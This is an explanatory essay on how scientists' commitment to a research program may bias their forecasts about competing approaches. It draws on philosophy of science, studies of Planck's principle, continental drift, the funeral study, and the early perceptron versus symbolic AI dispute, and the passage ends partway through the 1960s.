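# How commitment to a research program biases scientists' forecasts about competing approaches

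## What commitment to a research program is, and how it could distort a forecast

A funding agency asks a computer scientist how far neural networks will get in the next five years. The scientist has spent fifteen years on symbolic AI, which builds intelligence from explicit symbols, rules and logic. Neural networks, which learn from data, compete with symbolic AI for students and grants. The scientist understands the problem far better than anyone at the agency, but also has a lot to lose if neural networks advance very far in that time.

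Questions like this come up in every science, because most people who know a field well enough to forecast it have taken a side in it. Their forecasts could be wrong in more than one way. Own-program optimism means forecasting more or faster success for one's own approach than it achieves. Rival pessimism means forecasting less or slower success for a competing approach than it achieves. A researcher can show either without the other. For example, someone who thinks the whole field is stuck may be as pessimistic about their own approach as about its competitors. Slowness to change one's mind is separate from both, because it concerns how a person responds to new evidence, and people can be slow to abandon an opinion that happens to be right.

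### Programs and paradigms

A research program is a line of work that a community pursues over years, with core assumptions, methods and problems in common. The philosopher Imre Lakatos gave the term its usual meaning around 1970. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that, in his account, every program has a "hard core" of claims that its members decline to give up and a "protective belt" of further assumptions that they revise when a prediction fails. When Newtonian astronomers found a planet off its predicted path, they looked for an unseen body pulling on it rather than doubting the law of gravitation. Lakatos thought this was reasonable, up to a point. He called a program progressive while its successive theories kept predicting surprising new facts, some of which turned out true, and degenerating when they stopped doing so.

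Judging a program as progressive or degenerating means judging its record, which can mislead about its future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, judged in 1974 that the program explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. Thirteen years later, James Flynn reported large differences in scores between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental program took the lead. Lakatos always accepted that a degenerating program might recover, but he had no way to tell in advance which ones would.

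Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, used the word "paradigm" for something similar, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* describes as a framework that supplies scientists with puzzles to solve. Kuhn argued that when two paradigms compete, neither has solved most of the problems at stake, so the choice between them has to rest "less on past achievement than on future promise". Anyone who joins a young program has therefore made a forecast. People who stay with an old one have made a forecast too, since Kuhn traced their resistance to an assurance that the old paradigm will eventually solve all its problems. He defended that assurance, arguing that without it nobody would do the detailed work that finds out which problems a paradigm can solve.

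### Believing a theory and working on it

Commitment is a researcher's investment in a program: training, reputation, funding and, often, belief. Philosophers disagree about whether commitment requires belief, a dispute Jones lays out in *Is Scientific Theory-Commitment Doxastic or Practical?* (2003) ("doxastic" means having to do with belief). L. Jonathan Cohen held that commitment is a policy of using a theory as a premise in research, whether or not one feels it to be true, much as a defence lawyer proceeds on the client's innocence. He preferred commitment without belief, because real belief might make a scientist slower to switch when a better theory came along. Larry Laudan held that commitment is a belief that the theory is useful, meaning that it solves the problems the field cares about and will go on solving them, so on his view commitment is itself a forecast.

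Jones argues that scientists actually believe their theories. A lawyer can say "I treat him as innocent because that is my job", but nobody can say "I believe this theory because it made me famous" and go on believing it, since believing something means seeing oneself as seeking the truth. So if scientists' commitments are beliefs, scientists should readily find self-serving causes for their opponents' views but never for their own. Jones finds this pattern in interviews that the sociologists Gilbert and Mulkay conducted with biochemists during a 1970s dispute over how cells store energy. Biochemists on both sides attributed their own position to experiments and their opponents' to dogmatism, strong personalities or having too much invested in a theory to drop it.

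Etiquette might keep scientists from admitting such motives in public, which would explain the interviews equally well. Jones replies that people behave the same way in all theoretical argument. This does not fully answer the objection, because the same etiquette could apply in all theoretical argument too, and Jones grants that a full defence would need far more structured evidence.

Whoever is right about scientists' psychology, a forecaster should report only the belief, not the policy. Whether to work on a program depends on its odds of success, but also on how valuable success would be, the researcher's own skills and how many people are already working on it. The agency asked only about the odds. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought scientists' proper role was to supply probabilities, because people with different purposes could then each act on them. A researcher may sensibly spend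 a decade on a program with a one-in-five chance of success, but should still report that chance as one in five.

### Why a field gains when its members disagree

Suppose ten researchers can use two methods to work on a problem. If all ten use method A, it has a 60% chance of working. If seven use A and three use B, A's chance drops only to 55%, because the last few people add little, and B has a 30% chance. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one method works is 1 − (0.45 × 0.70), or 68.5%, which is better than 60% even though B will probably fail.

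The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a field of ambitious scientists may divide its labour better than a field of pure truth-seekers, who would all join the program most likely to succeed and leave nobody on the others. A LessWrong essay, *research motivations and the division of cognitive labor*, quotes him on the constructive role that vices "from greed to fraud" might play. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, applied the idea to the custom of giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first, however close the others were. He explains the custom as a way to spread resources across programs to society's benefit. A scientist who wants to be first has a reason to consider the less crowded method.

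The argument has problems of its own. Michael Weisberg reports in *Division of Cognitive Labor* that, in his work with Ryan Muldoon, slightly weakening two key assumptions made the Kitcher and Strevens models behave quite differently. Romero objects in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) that the defence of the priority rule assumes published findings will replicate.

Even if this argument for dividing labour works, it justifies three people in working on B but doesn't justify them in telling the agency that B has an 80% chance of success. They are just as useful to the field if they put the chance at 30%, and whoever divides the labour needs accurate estimates to do it well. One could reply that people won't spend years on a long shot unless they overestimate its chances. Kuhn thought something similar, that a new paradigm needs a few early supporters whose faith goes beyond the evidence.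 If so, a laboratory may have reason to tolerate the inflated estimate, though an outsider still has no reason to believe it.

### How commitment could turn into error

A research program's supporters can be biased even if researchers' initial estimates are right on average. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, shows that when rational people start from different assumptions and each picks the action that looks most likely to succeed, they tend to pick one whose chances they have overestimated. Suppose two programs each have a true 30% chance of success, and every researcher rates each program at either 20% or 40%, at random. Researchers join the program they rate higher and choose at random if the ratings are tied. Members then give their own program a 35% chance on average and the rival 25%. If selection is the cause, even the newest recruits should show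 both errors, and the errors should cancel in an average over the two camps, which matters for anyone combining several experts' forecasts.

Experience does not necessarily reduce overconfidence. The same economist's *Overconfidence by Bayesian Rational Agents* derives a related result, that people who update their beliefs as well as they can still give too much weight to information whose precision they overestimate, and tend to become more overconfident as they gather more data.

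Researchers may also misjudge a rival program simply because they know less about it. They know their own program's failed runs, recent fixes, and obstacles that look fatal on paper but are not, while they know the rival mostly through its published papers. This can make them too pessimistic, because a difficulty they have never worked on can look permanent, but it could also make them too optimistic, because journals mostly print successes. If ignorance were the only cause, we would expect larger errors about the rival than about their own program, with no consistent direction, and we would expect a few months in the rival's laboratory to shrink them.

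A less obvious difficulty faces people who have only ever devised one kind of theory. After Einstein proposed special relativity in 1905, physicists lost confidence in Lorentz's theory of the ether over the next decade, although they had hardly any new data bearing on it. Dellsén explains in *The Epistemic Impact of Theorizing* why they were right to do so. A careful reasoner spreads belief over the known theories and a "catch-all", the possibility that all of them are false. Suppose the known theories get 90% and the catch-all 10%. Someone then produces a plausible theory where everyone had thought there were none. If it deserves 40%, and 10% stays with theories nobody has yet conceived, the old theories must fall to 50%, because the total cannot exceed 100%.

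A community that seldom looks for alternatives will therefore overrate the theories it has, even if every member reasons impeccably. Dellsén's examples include evolutionary explanations of the female orgasm. Of the 21 that the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd reviewed, all but one treated it as an adaptation rather than a by-product, though the evidence did not support that preference. Dellsén is concerned with social and political biases that run through a whole community, but the reasoning seems to apply also to a camp trained in one family of methods. Its members can think of many repairs to their own method but few or none to a rival's. Their forecasts are likely to underestimate the chance that a method nobody has proposed will succeed, and to shift once somebody describes a good one, even before anyone tests it.

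Unlike the processes described above, motivated reasoning requires a researcher to want a particular answer. For that reason, MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, treats it separately from "cold" errors of thinking. Mercier and Heintz (2013), in *Scientists' Argumentative Reasoning*, explain it by arguing that human reasoning evolved for persuading others. On their account, people, including scientists, look for reasons that support their own side and check them only lightly, but judge other people's arguments rather well. If they are right, forecasts should be worst when a researcher works them out alone and should improve in argument with a capable opponent. If the motive is to protect an investment, the error should also grow with the size of the investment.

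Motivated reasoning is hard to distinguish from sound reasoning. A physicist should doubt a result that contradicts a well-tested theory, and Mercier and Heintz concede that many supposed demonstrations of bias are consistent with sound reasoning from a strong prior belief. Slowness to change one's mind is therefore weak evidence of error by itself. Asking the researcher doesn't help either if Jones is right that self-interest can sustain a belief only while the believer doesn't notice its influence.

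Finally, a scientist's public forecast can be wrong even when their private belief is accurate, because grant applications and interviews reward confidence. In survey results, a majority of tobacco companies' scientists acknowledged that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer. This surprised MacCoun, who had assumed, as most people do, that the companies' money had bought their scientists' opinions. If incentives distort only what scientists say publicly, their anonymous forecasts should differ from their signed ones. They should be most optimistic about their own program in front of funders, and most pessimistic about a rival program when the two compete for the same grant.

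### What would show a systematic misjudgment

Accusing a scientist of bias is easy, and the biochemists' interviews are a reason to consider who tends to do it. MacCoun describes several ways to establish bias. One is to compare two judges who disagree, but this shows only that at least one of them is wrong. Another is to run an experiment to show that a judge relies on an irrelevant cue or neglects a relevant one. A third is to compare the judgment with the truth. Social scientists often have no measure of the truth, but forecasts can be checked this way because the answer to a well-posed question eventually becomes known.

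The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over many questions. Lower scores are better. If a researcher gives an event a 10% chance, the score for that question is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

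The score also rewards honesty. If someone believes the probability is q but announces p, their expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster who cares about the score does best by announcing what they believe. This removes the temptation to exaggerate for an audience, as long as the forecaster cares more about the score than about the grant.

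Squaring hides whether a forecast was too high or too low, so one also needs to measure calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70 in 100 of them occur. Suppose members of a camp give a 20% chance to each of fifty milestones for the rival program, and the rival reaches twenty-five. Their forecasts show rival pessimism of 30 percentage points. The same comparison for their own milestones would show whether they are also too optimistic about their own program. Good calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful, since anyone who knows that a third of such milestones are met can give each one a one-third chance and be perfectly calibrated without helping the agency tell which ones will be met.

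A fair test therefore needs forecasts with dates and checkable terms, both of which "neural networks are a dead end" lacks. It needs enough forecasts with known outcomes, because events with a 10% chance still happen one time in ten. It also needs a comparison group. If neutral outsiders answering the same questions at the same time make the same mistake, the question was hard and commitment doesn't explain the mistake.

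The investigator must also choose forecasts without regard to how they turned out. People remember the eminent scientist who dismissed a program that later succeeded, but forget the many who were right to dismiss one. Urbach's verdict on IQ research is memorable because it turned out to be wrong, so it is useless for estimating how often such verdicts are wrong.

Even a careful test can miss bias in a forecast, because forecasts affect funding. If the agency believes the symbolic AI researcher and cuts its support for neural networks, progress on them will slow, and the researcher's forecast will get an excellent Brier score partly because it led to the cut.

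## Who resisted new theories in the natural sciences

Max Planck, the physicist who introduced the quantum, wrote in his 1948 autobiography that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it, not because it converts them. *The Development of Elementary Quantum Theory from 1900 to 1927* (2016) quotes the remark, which people usually shorten to "science advances one funeral at a time". If Planck was right, commitment does lasting damage to judgment, because people who chose the old theory can't recognise the success of the new one even when they see the evidence.

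Planck's own career is a poor example of his remark that new theories win acceptance as their opponents die. The sociologist Peter Messeri pointed out in 1988 that the remark grew out of an early dispute over Planck's work on the second law of thermodynamics. That work seems to have won general acceptance not much more than ten years after Planck's first failed attempts to get a hearing. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leader of the opposition, was only five years older than Planck, while Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work helped persuade physicists, was fourteen years older. According to Edge's *Science Advances By Funerals*, the acceptance of quantum theory did not depend on its opponents dying either.

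### Counting the converts

In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Planck's remark against British scientists' reception of Darwin. Nintil's *age and science*, a blog review of research on ageing scientists, gives their figures. Of 67 scientists, 50 had accepted evolution within ten years of the publication of *On the Origin of Species*, which is hard to reconcile with Planck's remark. The converts averaged 39.6 years of age and the holdouts 48.1, as Planck would have expected, but age explained less than 10% of the variation in who accepted the theory, and older converts took no longer than younger ones. Hektoen International describes a tally of 78 scientists' written opinions over the same decade that found no influence of age.

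A chapter in the *Handbook of Genius*, which Nintil also summarises, covers 28 controversies between 1543 and the 1960s, involving almost four thousand scientists. Those younger than average were 1.6 times as likely to support the new idea as those older than average, but the correlation between age and support varied widely between controversies. It ranged from −0.50 for Freud's psychoanalysis, where age accounts for a quarter of the variation in support, to +0.09 for nineteenth-century attempts to refute spontaneous generation, which is indistinguishable from zero.

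The strongest age effect in the collection is for psychoanalysis, which the young accepted more readily. Few people would now call psychoanalysis a scientific truth that older scientists were too rigid to see, so the effect may show only that young people like new ideas, good and bad. Most studies of Planck's remark can't separate openness from good judgment, because they follow the reception of theories that won. Everyone who resisted those theories turned out to be wrong, so a person who believed everything new would look like an excellent judge. Diamond ran a more informative test in 1988, on a supposed new form of water called polywater that turned out not to exist. Young scientists were no more likely than old ones to believe in it.

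### Geologists and moving continents

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. Most geologists rejected the idea in the 1920s, many of them scathingly. In the 1960s, measurements of the sea floor and of magnetism in old rocks revived it in a new form, plate tectonics, in which rigid plates carry the continents.

Messeri used the debate over continental drift to test whether age matters differently at different stages of a controversy. He used the publications of 96 North American earth scientists to identify the year each began working on the assumption that continents move. The few who had switched by 1963 were on average nineteen years further into their careers than those who had not. Among those who switched in 1964, the gap was twenty-three years. It began to narrow only in 1966, when opinion was turning,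 and then reversed as younger scientists switched in large numbers.

Messeri's explanation is that supporting a heretical theory is risky, and senior scientists can take that risk more safely. Once the new theory is respectable, the young have more reason to adopt it, since they have longer to benefit from it and less to relearn. A study of French chemists' conversion to Lavoisier's oxygen theory fits this pattern. The earliest converts were middle-aged men close to Lavoisier, and young chemists became noticeably quicker to convert only after 1785, when the theory was already winning.

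If job security explains the pattern, Messeri's publication counts measured what geologists worked on rather than what they believed. A thirty-year-old geologist who thought drift was probably right might still have written papers that assumed fixed continents, because those papers led to a job. In that case, the counts don't show whether young geologists' private forecasts were better or worse than their elders'.

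Age is also a crude proxy for commitment, since a young geologist may have built a career on fixed continents and an older one may not have. The Canadian geologist Tuzo Wilson was deeply committed to fixed continents. *Tuzo Wilson and the acceptance of pre-Mesozoic continental drift* (Hoffman, 2014) traces his opposition to drift to his early fieldwork in the Appalachians and the Canadian Shield, which convinced him that mountains had formed in much the same way throughout the Earth's history. This conflicted with Wegener's theory, in which the continents began moving only recently in geological terms. Between 1949 and 1960, Wilson and Adrian Scheidegger developed a rival model in which continents grew outward around fixed ancient cores. Wilson abruptly abandoned that model in 1961 under pressure from the magnetic evidence, and he later became one of the main contributors to plate tectonics.

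One man's conversion can't show that investment makes no difference in general, and there is some evidence that it matters. Bao, Lu and Li (2025) found in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* that machine-learning researchers who had succeeded with older methods were slower to take up neural networks after 2012. But researchers who stuck with familiar work also tended to publish more papers, so the slow adopters may have been following their incentives rather than misjudging neural networks. Based on the counts, I think age matters little and investment may matter more, though the evidence for investment is much thinner.

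Geologists' field experience probably mattered too. NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* describes Americans as the most hostile to drift and notes that few North American geologists had research interests in the Southern Hemisphere. Much of the best early evidence was there, in matching rocks and fossils on either side of the South Atlantic. Drift solved no pressing problem for someone who had worked only in North America. These geologists could have been pessimistic about drift because they did not know the evidence, rather than because they were loyal to a program, and a season of fieldwork in Brazil and South Africa might have changed their minds.

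Most geologists converted quickly once the decisive data arrived. The physicist James Trefil says the change took less than five years. Hugo Mercier, whose theory of reasoning predicts that scientists respond to good arguments, says the idea went from speculation to textbook example in a dozen years. He regards lifelong resisters like Joseph Priestley, who never accepted Lavoisier's chemistry, as exceptions. According to a broader review of the quantitative studies, cited in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, the evidence for Planck's principle is "generally mixed".

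Geologists' quick acceptance of continental drift in the 1960s does not excuse a bad forecast in the 1920s, but it is hard to say how bad the forecast was. Geologists who called drift nonsense might have meant different things. Wegener had no convincing mechanism for moving a continent, and Trefil notes that he also believed, wrongly, that the continents' average elevation would increase over time. A geologist who said in 1925 that Wegener's theory was false as stated was right. One who gave it a 5% chance of winning general acceptance within thirty years would have received an excellent Brier score. One who gave a 5% chance to the claim that continents move at all would have scored terribly if judged forty years later.

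### What happens when a star scientist dies

The best-known modern test of Planck's remark is *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), which examined what happened to areas of biomedical research when one of their leading figures died. The researchers identified 12,935 elite life scientists, about 5% of the American academic workforce in those fields, by their grants, citations, patents, prizes and membership of national academies. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61.

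The economists identified each scientist's subfields from the papers the scientist had published in the five years before death as last author, the position that biologists reserve for the head of the laboratory. For each paper, an algorithm found others on the same topic by comparing keywords, titles and abstracts. Each group of papers counted as a subfield and typically contained 50 to 100 papers by the year of death. The 452 scientists had 3,076 subfields.

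Subfields grow and fade whether or not anyone dies, so the economists needed a comparison. They matched each paper with others from the same journal and year whose last author was a star who was still alive. The matched papers had a similar number of authors and citations, and the two stars' ages differed by no more than five years. This produced 31,142 comparison subfields. The method, difference-in-differences, measures how much output changed after the death and subtracts the change over the same years in the matched subfields. In simplified form, the model is

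expected papers per year = exp(β₁ × after + β₂ × after × died + other terms),

where "after" is 1 in the years following the death (or the matched date), "died" is 1 if the subfield really lost its star, and the other terms allow for the calendar year, the subfield's age and its own typical level of output. The effect of the death is β₂.

After the star's death, output fell by 20.7% among people who had written with the star (β₂ = −0.232; exp(−0.232) ≈ 0.793). Output by everyone else rose by 8.6% (β₂ = 0.082), the same figure that Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015) had reported in the working paper. The standard error implies a plausible range of roughly 3% to 15% for that rise. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so total output rose by about 5%, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. All these figures exclude the star's own papers. *Does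 literature evolve one funeral at a time?* describes the subfields as collapsing after the deaths, which is true only of the collaborators' share.

The two groups of subfields had followed similar trends before the deaths, and the main results held whether the deaths were sudden or followed long illnesses. This makes it hard to argue that the subfields were already changing for some other reason. The rise also grew over the following years.

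The new papers came mostly from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield, rather than from the star's established competitors. They worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on research from elsewhere. The number of papers by non-collaborators that cited no work from the subfield rose by about 14%, while the number that cited such work did not rise. Many of the newcomers' papers were influential. The number of papers in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter fell slightly, if it changed at all.

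Azoulay and colleagues then asked what had kept these outsiders out. Deliberate obstruction by the stars seems unlikely, since in their last five years only three of the 452 sat on National Institutes of Health grant review panels, and another three edited journals. The stars' reputation looks more important. Outsiders' papers rose by about 13% after the death of a star with above-median citations, compared with 4% for stars below the median. In the more eminent stars' subfields, the rise was larger when researchers agreed less on topics and methods, and when few of the star's collaborators sat on grant panels. These are only correlations, and several are too noisy to be confident about.

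The economists' results can't show whether the stars displayed rival pessimism, because nobody recorded what the stars thought of the outsiders' methods. The economists measured who enters a field, which depends on expected credit, funding and colleagues as well as on anyone's estimate of scientific success. A star might have rated an outsider's approach quite accurately and still deterred the outsider, who expected to lose any competition for attention. In that case, the relevant forecast was the outsider's own forecast about recognition.

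Two further results count against reading the study as a story about old people defending old theories. First, most of the effect came from the subfields of stars who died relatively young, and it was small and uncertain for older stars. Second, the economists concluded that newcomers had added ideas without displacing the existing ones. They based this on an index of disruption, which measures whether later papers that cite a work also cite that work's sources. The second result therefore depends on the index, which Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject as a measure of innovation.

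They were criticizing a newer study that used the same kind of index on 12.5 million scientists. Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service, reports that scientists produced less disruptive papers as they aged, and that the average age of the papers they cited rose by about one month with each year of their lives. The citation result does not depend on the disputed index, but it is small, adding up to two and a half years over a thirty-year career. A scientist who cites older papers may also still forecast a new method's progress well.

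The funeral study matters to anyone who judges a scientist's forecast about a rival program by that program's later record. The outsiders who moved into the subfield after the star's death did not produce more papers in total, so they had been working on something else while the star was alive. A star who predicted in 1985 that outside methods would contribute little to the subfield over the next five years might have been right only because the people who could have proved the star wrong stayed away.

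### Challengers who deserved dismissal

Established scientists also reject many claims that deserve rejection. In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected French physicist, announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which he detected by a slight brightening of a faint light. Other French scientists soon reported seeing the brightening too. The American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory in 1904 and, in the dark, secretly removed a prism that the experiment needed, but the observers went on reporting the same readings.

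In the 1960s, Boris Deryagin and his colleagues in the Soviet Union studied polywater, a thick liquid that formed in very fine glass tubes. Its freezing and boiling points differed from those of ordinary water, and laboratories around the world began studying it. Sceptics suspected contamination, and chemical analysis proved them right. In 1973 Deryagin conceded that impurities explained the liquid's properties. In 1989 Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, two chemists at the University of Utah, announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a tabletop cell at room temperature. Physicists objected that fusion on that scale should have released enough neutrons to kill the experimenters, and most laboratories that tried to repeat the result failed.

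Some of cold fusion's critics had a stake in the outcome because they worked on conventional fusion, but they were right. Anyone who discounted their opinion because of that stake would have made a worse forecast. The challengers were committed too, and they made the larger errors. Blondlot, Deryagin, Pons and Fleischmann all expected far more from their own discoveries than came of them. All four were established scientists, and Fleischmann was a fellow of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science.

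The sceptics in these cases had better grounds than a general distrust of novelty. Wood had an experiment whose result depended on whether N-rays were real, and the physicists could calculate how much radiation to expect. Someone who distrusted every new theory would also have rejected all three claims, but would have wrongly rejected continental drift too.

### What blanket dismissal costs

Suppose that 100 challengers come forward with new theories and 10 of them succeed. The 10% is only for illustration, since failed challengers leave few traces and the true rate is hard to count. A sceptic gives every challenger a 2% chance. The sceptic's expected Brier score is

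0.10 × (0.02 − 1)² + 0.90 × (0.02 − 0)² = 0.0964.

A colleague who knows the base rate, the share of challengers who succeed, gives each of them 10% and scores

0.10 × (0.10 − 1)² + 0.90 × (0.10 − 0)² = 0.0900.

The sceptic's 2% forecast underestimates challengers by a factor of five, but it scores only 0.0064 worse on average than the accurate forecast of 10%. The sceptic gets the better score on the 90 of 100 questions where the challenger fails, because 2% is closer to zero than 10% is. The sceptic would therefore often look like the better forecaster over a short record, since there is a 35% chance that none of ten challengers succeeds. The expected gap between the two forecasters would reach twice its standard error only after about 225 challengers, far more than the 28 controversies in the *Handbook of Genius*.

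Neither forecaster can tell which challengers are more likely to succeed, and that ability would improve their scores more than getting the average right. Suppose a third forecaster gives a 40% chance to each of 20 promising challengers, of whom 8 succeed, and 2.5% to each of the other 80, of whom 2 succeed. This forecaster scores 0.0675. Raising every forecast from 2% to 10% improved the score by 0.0064, and sorting the challengers improves it by a further 0.0225, even though most of the promising ones still fail.

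A small difference in score can mean a large difference in money. Suppose there are 100 challengers, testing each one's idea costs $1 million, and a success is worth $20 million. A funder who believes the sceptic's 2% forecast expects $400,000 back from each test and pays for none. A funder who believes the 10% figure expects $2 million back from each test and pays for all of them, spending $100 million to gain $200 million. The sceptic would be right about 90 of the challengers, but the first funder would miss all 10 successes.

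## Neural networks and symbolic AI, 1958 to 2012

Early AI researchers needed money to build machines, so they often made public predictions about what the machines would be able to do. From the late 1950s, two programs competed for that money. Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon led symbolic AI. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, was the best-known supporter of neural networks, an approach also called connectionism. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) draws on interviews with people from both camps and the officials who funded them.

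### The perceptron and the problem it could not solve

Rosenblatt called his network a perceptron. The first large one, the Mark 1, had 400 light sensors, 512 "association units" and eight "response units". Fixed and mostly random wires ran from the sensors to the association units, so only the connections from the association units to the response units could learn. Each of those connections had an adjustable weight. A response unit multiplied each incoming signal v by its weight w, added the results, and fired if the total reached a threshold θ:

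output = 1 if w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise.

A trainer showed the machine examples and corrected its weights when it answered wrongly. Rosenblatt proved that if any set of weights solves a task, this procedure finds one after a finite number of corrections.

For some tasks no such weights exist. The simplest is exclusive-or, where a unit with two inputs must fire when exactly one of them is on.

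| Input 1 | Input 2 | Required output | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 < θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ ≥ θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ ≥ θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < θ |

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. The first condition makes θ positive, so 2θ is larger than θ, and so is w₁ + w₂. The fourth condition requires the sum to be smaller than θ, so no amount of training can produce weights that satisfy all four conditions.

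Adding one unit between the inputs and the output lets a network compute exclusive-or. Suppose both inputs connect to the output with weight 1, and the output's threshold is 0.5. The added "hidden" unit fires only when both inputs are on, and sends −2 to the output. With one input on, the output unit receives 1 and fires. With both on, it receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and does not fire. Researchers knew this by 1961, when J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or in a review to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks. Hawkins also pointed out that nobody had a general rule for training hidden units.

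### What Minsky and Papert proved, and what they guessed

In 1969 Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert, both at MIT, published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about single-layer machines. They asked how much of a large picture the association units need to see. The two-input puzzle was too small to answer this, since a perceptron can solve it if one association unit sees both inputs. They proved that a perceptron can tell whether the number of lit points is odd or even only if at least one unit sees every point. To tell whether a figure is all in one piece, it needs some units that see more and more points as the picture grows. In both cases the perceptron can't reach a judgment by combining only small, local observations, which had been its appeal.

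Minsky and Papert's argument about connected figures is short if each unit sees only a small circular patch. If a long figure is in two pieces, the response unit's total, S, must be below the threshold θ. Suppose a change at the left end would join the pieces. It must raise the total to at least θ, so it adds a positive amount a. A different change at the right end would also join them, and adds a positive amount b. Making both changes leaves the figure in two pieces again. But no unit sees both ends, so the total is now S + a + b, which is above θ, and the machine wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

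Minsky and Papert added that an ordinary computer program could solve this problem with very little memory. David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either, so a model of human perception doesn't have to. Bernard Widrow, who had led a neural network project at Stanford, told Olazaran that the theorems were "pretty much irrelevant" because his group was already working on more complicated networks. Both replies are fair, but neither man could point to a general method for training those networks.

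Minsky and Papert had no theorem about networks with more layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. They allowed that somebody might discover a powerful learning theorem. Many readers nevertheless took the book as proof that the whole approach had failed. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, blamed a culture in AI of seeking a general verdict on every mechanism, and said that more than half the book reported things perceptrons could do. Minsky had been less apologetic in 1981, before networks returned to favour. He told the writer Jeremy Bernstein that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons, "but our book put a stop to those".

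### What each camp predicted

The table lists the main forecasts from the first round of the dispute. The 1958 chess forecast comes from a paper by Simon and Newell in *Operations Research*. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in *Communications of the ACM*, quotes Simon's two forecasts from 1960. Rosenblatt's claim about a machine that needs no training, "we are now about to witness the birth of such a machine", comes from an article in his laboratory's magazine (Rosenblatt, 1958). Olazaran reproduces the rest.

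| Date | Forecaster and subject | Forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Simon and Newell, on symbolic AI | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Wrong: a computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997 |
| 1958 | Rosenblatt, on perceptrons | Later perceptrons will recognise people and call out their names | Too vague: no date |
| 1958 | Rosenblatt, on perceptrons | Instant speech translation needs one more, difficult, step | Too vague: a "step" has no length |
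| 1958 | Rosenblatt, on perceptrons | A machine that identifies its surroundings without human training is about to appear | Wrong |
| 1960 | Simon, on symbolic AI | Machines will be able to do every human job in organisations in much less than 25 years | Wrong |
| 1960 | Simon, on symbolic AI | Machines will match the brain's problem-solving within a decade | Wrong |
| 1961 | Minsky, on perceptrons | Simple random networks can probably never recognise figures with two separate parts | Right for single-layer machines |
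| 1962 | Rosenblatt, on perceptrons | Finding an efficient way to train earlier layers is a "mopping-up" job | Wrong: it took more than twenty years |
| 1969 | Minsky and Papert, on multilayer networks | Extending perceptrons to many layers is sterile | Wrong |
| 1970 | Minsky, on AI (he denied saying it) | A machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years | Wrong, if he said it |

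Rosenblatt's reputation for exaggeration comes mostly from a press event in July 1958. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy, which paid for the work, expected his perceptron to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious. In the demonstration, a simulated perceptron only had to judge whether a square was on the left or right of a field, and it was correct 97 times in 100. It worked by comparing which points were lit, so it couldn't have told squares from triangles if both could appear on either side.

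Rosenblatt admitted this limitation in a technical paper the same year, and in 1962 he published a list of fifteen unsolved problems with perceptrons. He was more careful with colleagues than with reporters, but even this list contained a bad forecast. He thought the most baffling problems were separating a figure from its background and recognising abstract relations. He classed the first twelve problems, including how to train the earlier layers, as mopping-up. His own group was still working on that training problem in July 1963, when a report he edited opened with a paper on learning in perceptrons with an additional layer (Rosenblatt, 1963).

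Rosenblatt's score isn't worse partly because he dated so few of his forecasts. An undated forecast of success can't be refuted, because the machine could still be built later, but a single good result refutes an undated forecast of failure, such as "sterile", and nothing can confirm it. Simon deserves some credit for dating his forecasts, even though he was wrong each time.

### How an open question came to look settled

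Two of the three main American neural network projects had already stopped by 1966. This doesn't fit well with the common view, which the Open University describes to its students, that the 1969 book *Perceptrons* ended the generous funding for perceptrons.

Widrow's group at Stanford had tried for years to train networks with several adjustable layers, but Widrow told Olazaran, "I couldn't imagine anything to do it." The group moved to adaptive antennas, where its learning rule for a single layer worked very well, and other engineers later used the same rule in modems. At the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), money for a network machine called Minos was running out by the mid-1960s. The SRI group hired Bertram Raphael, a student of Minsky's, to teach its members the programming language of symbolic AI, and began building a robot. Nils Nilsson, one of the group's leaders, recalled thinking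 that they had taken networks about as far as they could.

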